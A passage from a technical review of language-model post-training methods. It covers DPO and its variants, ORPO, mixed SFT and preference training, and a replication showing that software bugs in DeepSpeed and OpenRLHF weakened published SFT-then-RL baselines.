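where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences, which gives the loss that *Metis-SPECS* (2025) states:

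$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The model normally starts as a copy of the reference, so the margin $h$ is initially 0 and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Each update follows $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(h))$. The multiplier starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows.

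### How both probabilities can fall

The loss depends only on the margin. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the margin can grow while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.10, and $\beta=0.1$:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss | $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ |
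|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 | 2.30 |
| Preferred response rises | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.616 | 0.69 |
| Both responses fall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.616 | 3.00 |

The last two rows have the same DPO loss because the preferred response is five times as likely as the rejected one in both. But in the last row, the model writes the preferred response half as often as before, and 94% of the probability is on responses that nobody compared.

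A DPO step can lower the preferred response's probability because responses share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable score, a small step would always raise that probability. Suppose the preferred answer contains one worked example, the rejected answer none, and the model's other likely answers three. Strengthening a general tendency towards worked examples widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. But it favours the answers with three examples most, so the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers can fall.

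*AdaDPO* (2026) attributes DPO's imbalance to larger gradients on the rejected response. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so in the last row it is five times as large for the rejected response. AdaDPO makes the two derivatives equal in size by giving the responses separate coefficients, with $\beta_w/\beta_l=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. But if the model favours the rejected response five to one, the preferred response gets only a fifth of the other's coefficient, so the push to raise its probability is weakest on pairs that the model gets wrong.

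### A likelihood term on the preferred response

A more direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

PPO-ptx used a similar term on pretraining text. In the example, DPO's loss falls by 0.077 when both responses become less likely, while the likelihood loss rises by 0.69. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.11, the combined loss therefore ends up higher than it was before training. The likelihood term also keeps its full weight after DPO's multiplier has shrunk, so late in training the model may mostly be imitating the preferred responses.

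Two groups arrived at this objective in different ways in 2024. Pang and colleagues used it to train a model on reasoning problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and they train it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then repeat the process with the updated model. They divide the likelihood term by the length of the response. Because the model wrote the preferred solutions itself, this term adds no expert text to the training.

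Liu and colleagues, a different group from those behind SuperRL and UFT, derived the term as protection against over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in a reward estimated from limited data. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)\Big\}.$$

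Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is large for rewards that fit the recorded preferences badly, so $\eta$ controls how implausible the reward can be. Under suitable conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The best policy for each reward then has the known formula, and substituting it leaves, up to a constant, $\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ minus $\beta$ times the average log-probability of the baseline's responses. Using the preferred responses as the baseline gives the joint loss with $\lambda=\beta/\eta$. Jiang and colleagues describe the added loss more simply, as SFT on samples from the base model.

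The right value of $\lambda$ is hard to carry over from one paper to another. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests five values from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. At 0.5, the two terms were about equal when training began. Since DPO's loss starts at 0.69, the likelihood loss before weighting must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but not as a total for a whole answer. If the loss was averaged per token, a $\lambda$ of 0.03 adds only 0.0001 to the multiplier on each token of a 300-token answer, compared with DPO's initial 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. Summing over tokens instead would make the same $\lambda$ 300 times as strong.

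### ORPO: one stage and no reference model

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, starts from the SFT loss and adds a preference term. It first takes the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, $P(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and converts it to odds, $P(y)/(1-P(y))$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)/(1-P(y_w))}{P(y_l)/(1-P(y_l))}\right).$$

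Suppose $P$ is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.7 for the rejected one. The odds are 4 and 2.33, so the preference term is 0.46 before weighting. If the two values fall to 0.5 and 0.2, the preference term drops to 0.22, but the SFT term rises from 0.22 to 0.69. With $\lambda=0.1$, the total rises from 0.27 to 0.72, so the combined loss penalises this change.

ORPO saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs, but its results have been modest. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reprints AlpacaEval 2 scores from the paper on SimPO, another method without a reference model. After an adjustment for answer length, Llama-3-8B won 14.7% of comparisons when trained with ORPO and 17.4% when trained with R-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 12.2% and 17.6%. These scores depend on how well the SimPO team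 tuned each method.

### Fixed pairs and newly sampled pairs

The most common form of DPO uses fixed pairs of responses that other models wrote before training began, so the pairs are off-policy, as demonstrations are. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes an on-policy version in which the model writes new responses and a judge ranks them. A compromise that takes less compute is to sample pairs once from the starting model, though these become off-policy as training proceeds.

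When the preference pairs come from a fixed dataset, a likelihood term raises the probability of text the model didn't write, so it has the same mismatch between training text and model output as SFT, whereas with pairs sampled from the model, it makes the model more likely to produce text it already writes.

WPO (2024) keeps the preference pairs fixed but multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the current policy. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* notes that WPO retains DPO's relative margin, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can still fall.

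In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared the two sources of pairs using the same DPO algorithm. For about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they used either the existing responses from a pool of models or new samples from the starting model, which they loosely count as on-policy. A reward model scored the samples, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a pair.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own samples gave higher AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates than fixed pairs on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0). Fixed pairs gave higher win rates on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Answer length did not explain the pattern. The smaller differences are uncertain because each category contains only some of the benchmark's prompts, and a win rate does not directly measure whether a mathematical answer is correct.

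SimpleMix draws responses from both sources with equal probability and applies ordinary DPO. HyPO, a baseline, uses fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on new samples from the current model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent.

| Training | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
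| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Fixed pairs | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own samples | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| SimpleMix | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

In their abstract, Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points over DPO with a single source. But that figure matches only the Tulu results, and the average gain for Llama is about 3.0. All methods used the same number of training pairs, so the gain did not come from extra data.

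Greater variety alone is an unlikely explanation. Sampling the model's own responses at higher temperatures made them more varied but worse, and the win rate fell from 26.9 to 26.2. Quality mattered more. SimpleMix improved further when only the 40% of fixed pairs with the highest rewards were kept and mixed with an equal number of the model's own pairs.

### Alternating between demonstrations and preferences

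The demonstrations can also come from a separate dataset from the preferred responses, as they do in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024). They argue that when SFT and DPO are run one after the other, in either order, the second stage gradually makes the model forget what it learned in the first, because it optimises only its own loss. In their view, DPO's reference model doesn't prevent this because it constrains the model only on prompts from the preference dataset.

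They measure the compromise with

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta),$$

where $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ are the average losses on the two datasets. They prove that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible $f_\lambda$ however long both stages last. This is a narrower claim than it sounds. A very long second stage ends near the best solution for SFT alone, which need not be the best compromise. The theorem also covers the order that developers use when they fine-tune an already aligned model, not the more common SFT followed by DPO, and it doesn't rule out stopping the second stage early.

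Before each update, their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses the DPO loss with probability $\lambda$ and the SFT loss otherwise. The average update is then the gradient of $f_\lambda$, as with SASR's random switching. For a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, they prove that the distance from the best compromise after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this bound nearly sevenfold.

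MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that is further from its own optimum. It compares

$$\lambda\,(f_{\text{DPO}}-f_{\text{DPO}}^*) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)\,(f_{\text{SFT}}-f_{\text{SFT}}^*)$$

on the current batches and updates whichever is larger. The starred values are the lowest losses that separate training runs reach. Take $\lambda=0.5$, with best losses of 0.30 for DPO and 1.20 for SFT:

1. The DPO batch has a loss of 0.69 and the SFT batch 1.40. The weighted gaps are $0.5\times0.39=0.195$ and $0.5\times0.20=0.10$, so MAXRIGHT takes a DPO step.
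2. On the next batches, DPO's loss is 0.45 and SFT's has risen to 1.50. The gaps are now 0.075 and 0.15, so MAXRIGHT takes an SFT step.

With $\lambda=0.75$, the second step would have used DPO instead, because its weighted gap would have been 0.113, against 0.075 for SFT. The choice also depends on the scale of each loss. Summing the SFT loss over tokens instead of averaging it would make its gap hundreds of times larger, so nearly every step would use SFT.

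Computing both losses at every step is slow, so a faster version computes both only every $k$ steps. In between, it updates only the stored gap for the loss it is training on. In tests on the small model Pythia-1B, computing both losses only every 1,000 steps made the model swing between the two objectives.

The larger experiment trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to general instructions, and the preference pairs came from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against the preferred responses in that dataset. The columns give the share of training devoted to DPO, and "Mix" minimises $f_\lambda$ directly.

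| Method | MMLU, 25% | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 75% | Win rate, 25% | Win rate, 50% | Win rate, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

All three joint methods beat sequential training on win rate by 18 to 31 points. The MMLU results don't support the paper's claim of a consistent advantage, because MAXRIGHT trails sequential training at 25% and ALRIGHT trails it at 50%. ALRIGHT and Mix follow the same objective on average but differ by 3.2 points on MMLU at 75%, so gaps of that size may be noise. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) rates the forgetting in this work as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

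The large gains in win rate may come more from the demonstrations than from better preference learning. When asked what goes in a tackle box, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT gave organised answers close to GPT-4's usual style, while the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." Some of the preferred responses are also poor, such as one on teaching children to cooperate that suggests punishing them when they don't. Beating such responses is a weak test of preference learning, and training a model to imitate them through a likelihood term would be a mistake. Neither win rate nor MMLU measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which matters most when developers fine-tune an aligned model.

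ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little more time than sequential training, while Mix took up to 58% longer on the larger model. Fernando and colleagues attribute this partly to holding the calculations for both losses in memory. A developer can avoid holding both at once by computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them, but each step still processes two batches.

### SFT as learning an implicit reward

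Wang and colleagues, a different group from BEPA's, connect SFT and DPO more closely. DPO fits an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to preferences. They argue that SFT fits the same kind of reward to demonstrations.

Their derivation begins with a policy that should match the expert while staying close to the reference model. They minimise a divergence $D_f$ between the two policies' distributions over states and actions, plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. An equivalent problem searches for a reward $r$:

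$$\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[f^*(-r)\big] + \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The function $f^*$ depends on the divergence. The inner maximum is the KL-penalised problem that DPO solves, so the reward can again be written in terms of the policy. If $f^*(t)=t$, the objective becomes the average of $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over expert demonstrations, plus terms treated as constants, which is the SFT objective. The reference model appears only in one of those constants, so it drops out of the gradient, and nothing in SFT limits how far the model moves from it.

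Wang and colleagues obtain $f^*(t)=t$ from the total variation divergence, but the formula holds for that divergence only when $t$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Without this limit, the corresponding divergence is zero for an exact match with the expert and infinite otherwise. A KL penalty then has no effect, because staying close to the reference cannot make up for an imperfect match. This still describes SFT's goal fairly well, but the penalty disappears because the objective demands an exact copy.

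Their main correction is a lower SFT learning rate, which keeps the model nearer its starting point. They cut the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. The relative gain for Mistral is 38%, more than the 25% they state. Their baselines were public models, so differences in training code may have contributed. The gains would also be unsurprising if the usual learning rate were too high.

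The second correction, a more direct test of the theory, uses two other divergences, Pearson $\chi^2$ and squared Hellinger, to give SFT losses in which the reference model still affects the gradient. Both lowered the win rate after SFT but raised it after DPO. For Mistral, the win rates after DPO were 23.1% and 23.6%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate. For Llama, the gains were less than one percentage point. This agrees with PEAR's finding that a stronger model after SFT can be a worse starting point for the next stage.

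### Changing the balance during training

If SFT and DPO both fit an implicit reward, combining their losses seems natural. Wang and colleagues tried this with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$, adjusting $\lambda$ according to how often the model ranked the preferred response higher. Every setting gave poor results. The rule printed in their paper may explain this, because it halves $\lambda$ when this accuracy is too low and doubles it otherwise, which weakens the preference loss when it is most needed. If their code follows the same rule, the failure is little evidence against adjusting loss weights in general.

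They also split both datasets into four parts and alternated SFT and DPO stages. The length-adjusted win rates were:

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each later SFT stage erased the gain from the DPO stage before it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting, but long stages can make the model swing between two optima even when a good compromise exists. For this reason, Fernando and colleagues alternate single updates on the two objectives. The two experiments used different data, models and learning rates, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from how often training switches.

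*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) proposes a smoother change for programming tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ stays low while the model assigns the preferred code a low probability, so training starts as almost pure SFT. The DPO term dominates as $\alpha$ rises. In a test on preferences for efficient code, the method gave preferred solutions a higher probability than SFT alone did. This is useful evidence that the method counters the fall in probability of both preferred and rejected solutions, but a more probable reference solution doesn't guarantee that the model's own programs run faster.

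## Do combined methods beat supervised training followed by reinforcement learning?

Most papers on combined methods report higher scores than SFT followed by RL. Those comparisons are reliable only if the two-stage baseline is sound, and several papers rely on the same one. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the apparent advantage to software bugs that weakened this baseline. Once the bugs were fixed, SFT followed by RL scored higher in mathematics than LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT.

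### An optimiser that ignored most of each batch

Each SFT update in these experiments uses the average gradient over 64 demonstrations. That many long solutions rarely fit in a GPU's memory at once, so training software splits them into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training on many GPUs, can save more memory by running the optimiser on the CPU, but it must then copy the accumulated gradient there from the GPU.

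From September 2024, DeepSpeed made this copy only after the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimiser never received them.

Suppose four micro-batches give one parameter gradients of 0.8, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.2. Their average is −0.1, so the optimiser should raise the parameter slightly. With the fault, it receives only the first gradient's share, $0.8/4=0.2$, and lowers the parameter. Over many batches, the first micro-batch's gradient still points in the right direction on average, but the model learns from far fewer demonstrations. With four GPUs and one demonstration per micro-batch, 60 of the 64 demonstrations would have no effect.

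Training continued without an error message. The main symptoms were unusually small gradients and a shifted training loss, which are easy to miss without a second implementation to compare against.

### An average that overweighted short batches

The other fault was in OpenRLHF, an open-source training program. The SFT loss should average over all the demonstration tokens in a batch, so that each token counts equally. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each small batch and then averaged the results.

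If one small batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is $(200+900)/1{,}000=1.1$. OpenRLHF would instead average the two losses to get 1.5, so each token in the 100-token batch would count nine times as much as one in the 900-token batch. This calculation is harmless in pretraining, where developers usually pack every batch with the same number of tokens. Demonstrations vary in length, so the error affects almost every SFT step.

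### Why the baselines suffered more

LUFFY's developers trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, running the optimiser on the CPU. They built LUFFY in verl, a training program that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The optimiser fault therefore weakened their SFT model and the RL run that started from it, but could not affect LUFFY.

The averaging fault was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

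It is less certain how far the faults affected other papers. Prefix-RFT took its baselines from the LUFFY paper. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, which can have both faults, but its developers have not released the settings that would confirm them. HPT gives no details of its SFT run. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate used in LUFFY and ReLIFT.

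### What each repair was worth

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the original OpenRLHF code, with each of the two repairs applied separately, and with both applied together. They also ran SFT in verl as an independent check. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| SFT code | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Average |
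|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both faults | 25.8 | 85.9 | 43.8 | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 28.7 | 85.5 | 44.0 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser repaired | 35.1 | 88.6 | 49.4 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 34.9 | 89.7 | 49.8 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 33.6 | 90.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Fixing the optimiser alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. Fixing the averaging added less than a point, which is close to the variation between runs. The repaired code and verl agree, which is good evidence that no other large fault remains in either.

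The two faults may not fully explain why the published baseline is weak. Zhong and colleagues list individual SFT scores whose averages match those in the LUFFY paper. These scores average 44.4 on these six benchmarks, almost four points below the run in which Limozin and colleagues left both faults in place. The gap could come from a different number of micro-batches, which changes how much data the optimiser ignores, or from other differences in training or evaluation.

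For SRFT, the learning rate and related settings mattered about as much as the software faults did elsewhere. SFT averaged 48.3 with the settings from the SRFT paper and 53.8 with those from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers. Using the latter settings reduces SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The corrected comparison

For the full comparison, Limozin and colleagues trained on the about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions that all five combined methods had used. They ran three epochs of SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt, and repeated both stages with three random seeds. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and copied the other three methods' scores from their papers. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the other column averages ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

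| Training | Source of score | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | New, three runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | New, three runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | New, one run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| LUFFY | Published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | New, one run | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| ReLIFT | Published | – | 59.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | Published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | Published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | Published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

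SFT followed by RL scored 3.8 points higher in mathematics than SRFT, the best combined method. SRFT's average is lower here than the 59.5 in its own paper because this set adds AIME 2025, where SRFT scored 21.6. Repaired SFT alone came within a point of SRFT and scored higher than LUFFY and Prefix-RFT.

The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, which has seen less mathematics in pretraining. SFT averaged 33.9 across five benchmarks, and SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7. HPT was the best combined method at 21.5, and the others scored between 14.4 and 17.0.

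Limozin and colleagues attribute this to how often the model succeeds when RL begins. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the available reward at the first RL step, so most groups probably contained a success. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. This fits their explanation, because GRPO gets no signal from a group when every rollout fails. However, the model had already seen full solutions to the same problems three times during SFT, so some of the initial reward may reflect memorisation.

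On a weak model, the two-stage order may also win partly because it trains much more intensively on the demonstrations. Its three SFT epochs process about 138,000 demonstrations, counting repeats, compared with 64,000 in LUFFY's 500 steps and about 8,800 in ReLIFT's 138 SFT updates. Its SFT stage also uses a learning rate 50 times that of its RL stage. HPT's position is consistent with this explanation, because HPT applies ordinary SFT to problems that the model mostly fails. A developer could also train more intensively on demonstrations within a combined method.

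### How secure the ranking is

On tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored 2.6 points higher than SFT followed by RL. Most of the difference came from a subset of GPQA, a difficult science test, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the two-stage model scored 40.6. The subset has only 198 questions, so that gap is about 11 or 12 answers. The result is still evidence against a general claim that the two-stage order is better.

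The two-stage order nevertheless did far better in other subjects than earlier papers had suggested. It averaged 59.9 here, compared with 44.8 in the LUFFY paper. The SFT repairs don't explain the whole difference. On GPQA, where questions have four options, repaired SFT alone still scored 24.6, about the same as guessing. RL then raised the score by 16 points, whereas the older two-stage model scored only 24.2 after RL. The RL stages may therefore have differed as well.

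The size of the gap in mathematics is uncertain because LUFFY and ReLIFT scored lower in the reruns than in their published results. LUFFY's average was 3.8 points lower, and ReLIFT's was 2.0 points lower on the five mathematics benchmarks its developers reported. If the new evaluation was stricter, SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT would probably score lower under it too, and the lead of two-stage training would grow. If the reruns were imperfect copies, they are weak evidence about the original methods. Either way, SFT followed by RL also beat the published scores.

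The three copied scores on Llama came from runs with a simpler prompt template. The template is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap, because LUFFY and ReLIFT scored in the same low range when Limozin and colleagues reran them with the full template.

The comparison also leaves out combined training that starts from a good SFT model, which Limozin and colleagues acknowledge might bring further gains. Their results therefore undermine the claim that one combined stage can replace SFT followed by RL, but they don't show that demonstrations are useless once RL begins.

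### What the two orders cost

Limozin and colleagues estimate compute from the number of tokens each method processes. For each parameter, training takes about 6 operations per token, and generating a rollout takes another 2. At equal lengths, generating and training on 8 rollouts therefore takes more than ten times as much compute as one SFT pass over a demonstration.

They also tested a shorter pipeline with only 50 RL steps, at five times the usual RL learning rate. The table gives their estimates, except for the last row, which is calculated from their formula and response length for all 500 steps. The scores for LUFFY and ReLIFT are from the reruns.

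| Training | Operations ($\times10^{19}$) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 3.6 | 55.6 |
| LUFFY | 6.7 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | about 14.5 | 57.0 |

The short pipeline was more accurate than LUFFY and ReLIFT and used less compute than either. The full pipeline, which produced the headline score, used more than twice as much compute as LUFFY. The last 450 steps accounted for roughly three quarters of that compute and added only 1.4 points in mathematics, so a developer with limited compute would have little reason to run them.

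These estimates leave out the resources needed to write the demonstrations and to run the finished model. Including the demonstrations could favour ReLIFT, which uses fewer of them. As for running the model, responses from the two-stage model averaged about 3,700 tokens late in training, while the estimates are based on assumed lengths of 2,200 tokens for LUFFY and 3,000 for ReLIFT.

### Replies and later comparisons

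The five methods' developers do not appear to have published replies. Some later work still uses the old baseline. In their October 2026 paper on MOER, Zhong and colleagues report averages of 48.2 in mathematics and 44.8 outside it for SFT followed by RL, the same as in the LUFFY paper. They do not cite the replication. MOER scores 49.1 in mathematics, above that baseline but below the 52.2 from repaired SFT alone.

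Their own reruns of combined methods also scored low. LUFFY averaged 48.4, ReLIFT 48.6 and Prefix-RFT 44.3, which is 7.5 points below Prefix-RFT's published score. The published scores of combined methods may therefore be hard to reproduce even where no one has found a fault.

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) favoured SFT followed by RL before the software faults were discovered. It recommends starting RL when SFT stops reducing the loss on held-out demonstrations. It also finds that the number of demonstrations largely determines final performance. These results cover only mathematics with solutions in DeepSeek-R1's style, so they support the ranking within the same narrow setting.

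*Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) compares applying distillation and reinforcement learning in sequence with applying them together. It uses on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores text that the student wrote. Sixty steps of distillation followed by GRPO beat every method that applied both signals in the same update. The tasks included logic puzzles such as Knights and Knaves, where the solver must work out who is lying. Since the student writes all the training text, an unfamiliar expert style can't explain why the joint methods did worse. Separating the stages may help because the model reaches a useful success rate before it starts learning from rewards.

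*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) examines training on ordinary mathematical solutions that lack long reasoning. SFT on a mixture of these and long worked solutions, followed by RL with verifiable rewards, outscored versions that added an RL stage in between, where the model reasoned before predicting the next part of a text. This added stage is not one of the combined methods, but the result again shows that a more elaborate pipeline may add nothing to a well-trained SFT model.

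*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a more mixed result with partly pretrained models. At each step, the method calculates an SFT update and an RL update from the same parameters, using separate optimisers. Compared with models trained with SFT or RL directly, the resulting model solved more problems when given many attempts, but was less accurate on a single attempt. It also kept its abilities outside mathematics, where every recipe with a dedicated SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. Together with SRFT's lead in other subjects, this suggests that preserving general abilities is a better reason to combine the signals than improving accuracy in mathematics.

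### When demonstrations are scarce

Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 demonstrations for SFT. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) studies what a model can learn from 128. Its method, FEST, runs GRPO on thousands of problems with known answers but no worked solutions. On the 128 problems with demonstrations, it adds a DPO loss that treats the demonstration as preferred and the model's own new rollout as rejected.

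DPO's shrinking multiplier limits overfitting to so few examples. With $\beta=0.01$, the multiplier starts at 0.005 and falls to about 0.0005 once the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference model reaches 300. For a 4,000-token solution, that difference is less than 0.1 per token. FEST also varies $\beta$ with the model's success on the problem.

DPO's gradients were at least a hundred times as large as GRPO's, which made the two losses hard to balance. A second version, FEST-GRPO, therefore splits the DPO gradient into its two parts. It uses weighted SFT to raise the demonstration's probability and a clipped GRPO loss to lower the rollout's.

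Yan, Schwing and Wang implemented several methods in one codebase and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 600 steps. The methods below all used the same 128 demonstrations, except the RL runs, which used no expert solutions.

| Training | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once in 8 attempts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 39.8 | 59.7 | 34.8 |
| RL, including the 128 problems | 40.6 | 54.8 | 33.2 |
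| LUFFY | 37.9 | 55.9 | 31.7 |
| CHORD with token weights | 37.6 | 55.2 | 35.8 |
| HPT | 38.8 | 58.1 | 32.8 |
| ReLIFT | 40.5 | 56.7 | 34.0 |
| FEST-DPO | 42.0 | 60.1 | 38.7 |
| FEST-GRPO | 42.4 | 61.1 | 36.3 |

LUFFY, CHORD and HPT did worse than RL without demonstrations, and ReLIFT did only slightly better. Most of these methods were designed for more demonstrations, so this is a hard test for them. FEST beat RL by 2.2 to 2.6 points in mathematics. With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, it led by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The reported error margins cover variation between repeated attempts by one trained model, not between training runs.

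The comparison does not include SFT followed by RL. Yan, Schwing and Wang tried SFT alone on the 128 demonstrations but stopped early because it overfitted quickly. That doesn't rule out a benefit from a very short SFT stage before RL. The closest evidence is an ablation that combined RL with SFT on the 128 demonstrations and reduced the SFT weight during training. It scored 39.9, almost the same as RL alone. Although the ablation did not test a short SFT stage before RL, it suggests that one would add little here.

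Better tuning of the combined methods might narrow the two-stage lead. When Yan, Schwing and Wang raised the learning rate for RL alone from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, it matched ReLIFT trained on the full dataset. Higher rates also improved LUFFY and ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues kept the original settings when they reran those two methods, but used the higher rate in their own 50-step pipeline. The FEST experiments used a smaller model and don't show how much the lead would narrow.

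It also weakens an argument that the software faults didn't affect. Fu and colleagues report SRFT's main gain relative to RL without demonstrations, so a better SFT baseline doesn't change that gain, but a better-tuned RL baseline could.

### Instruction-tuned models and other tasks

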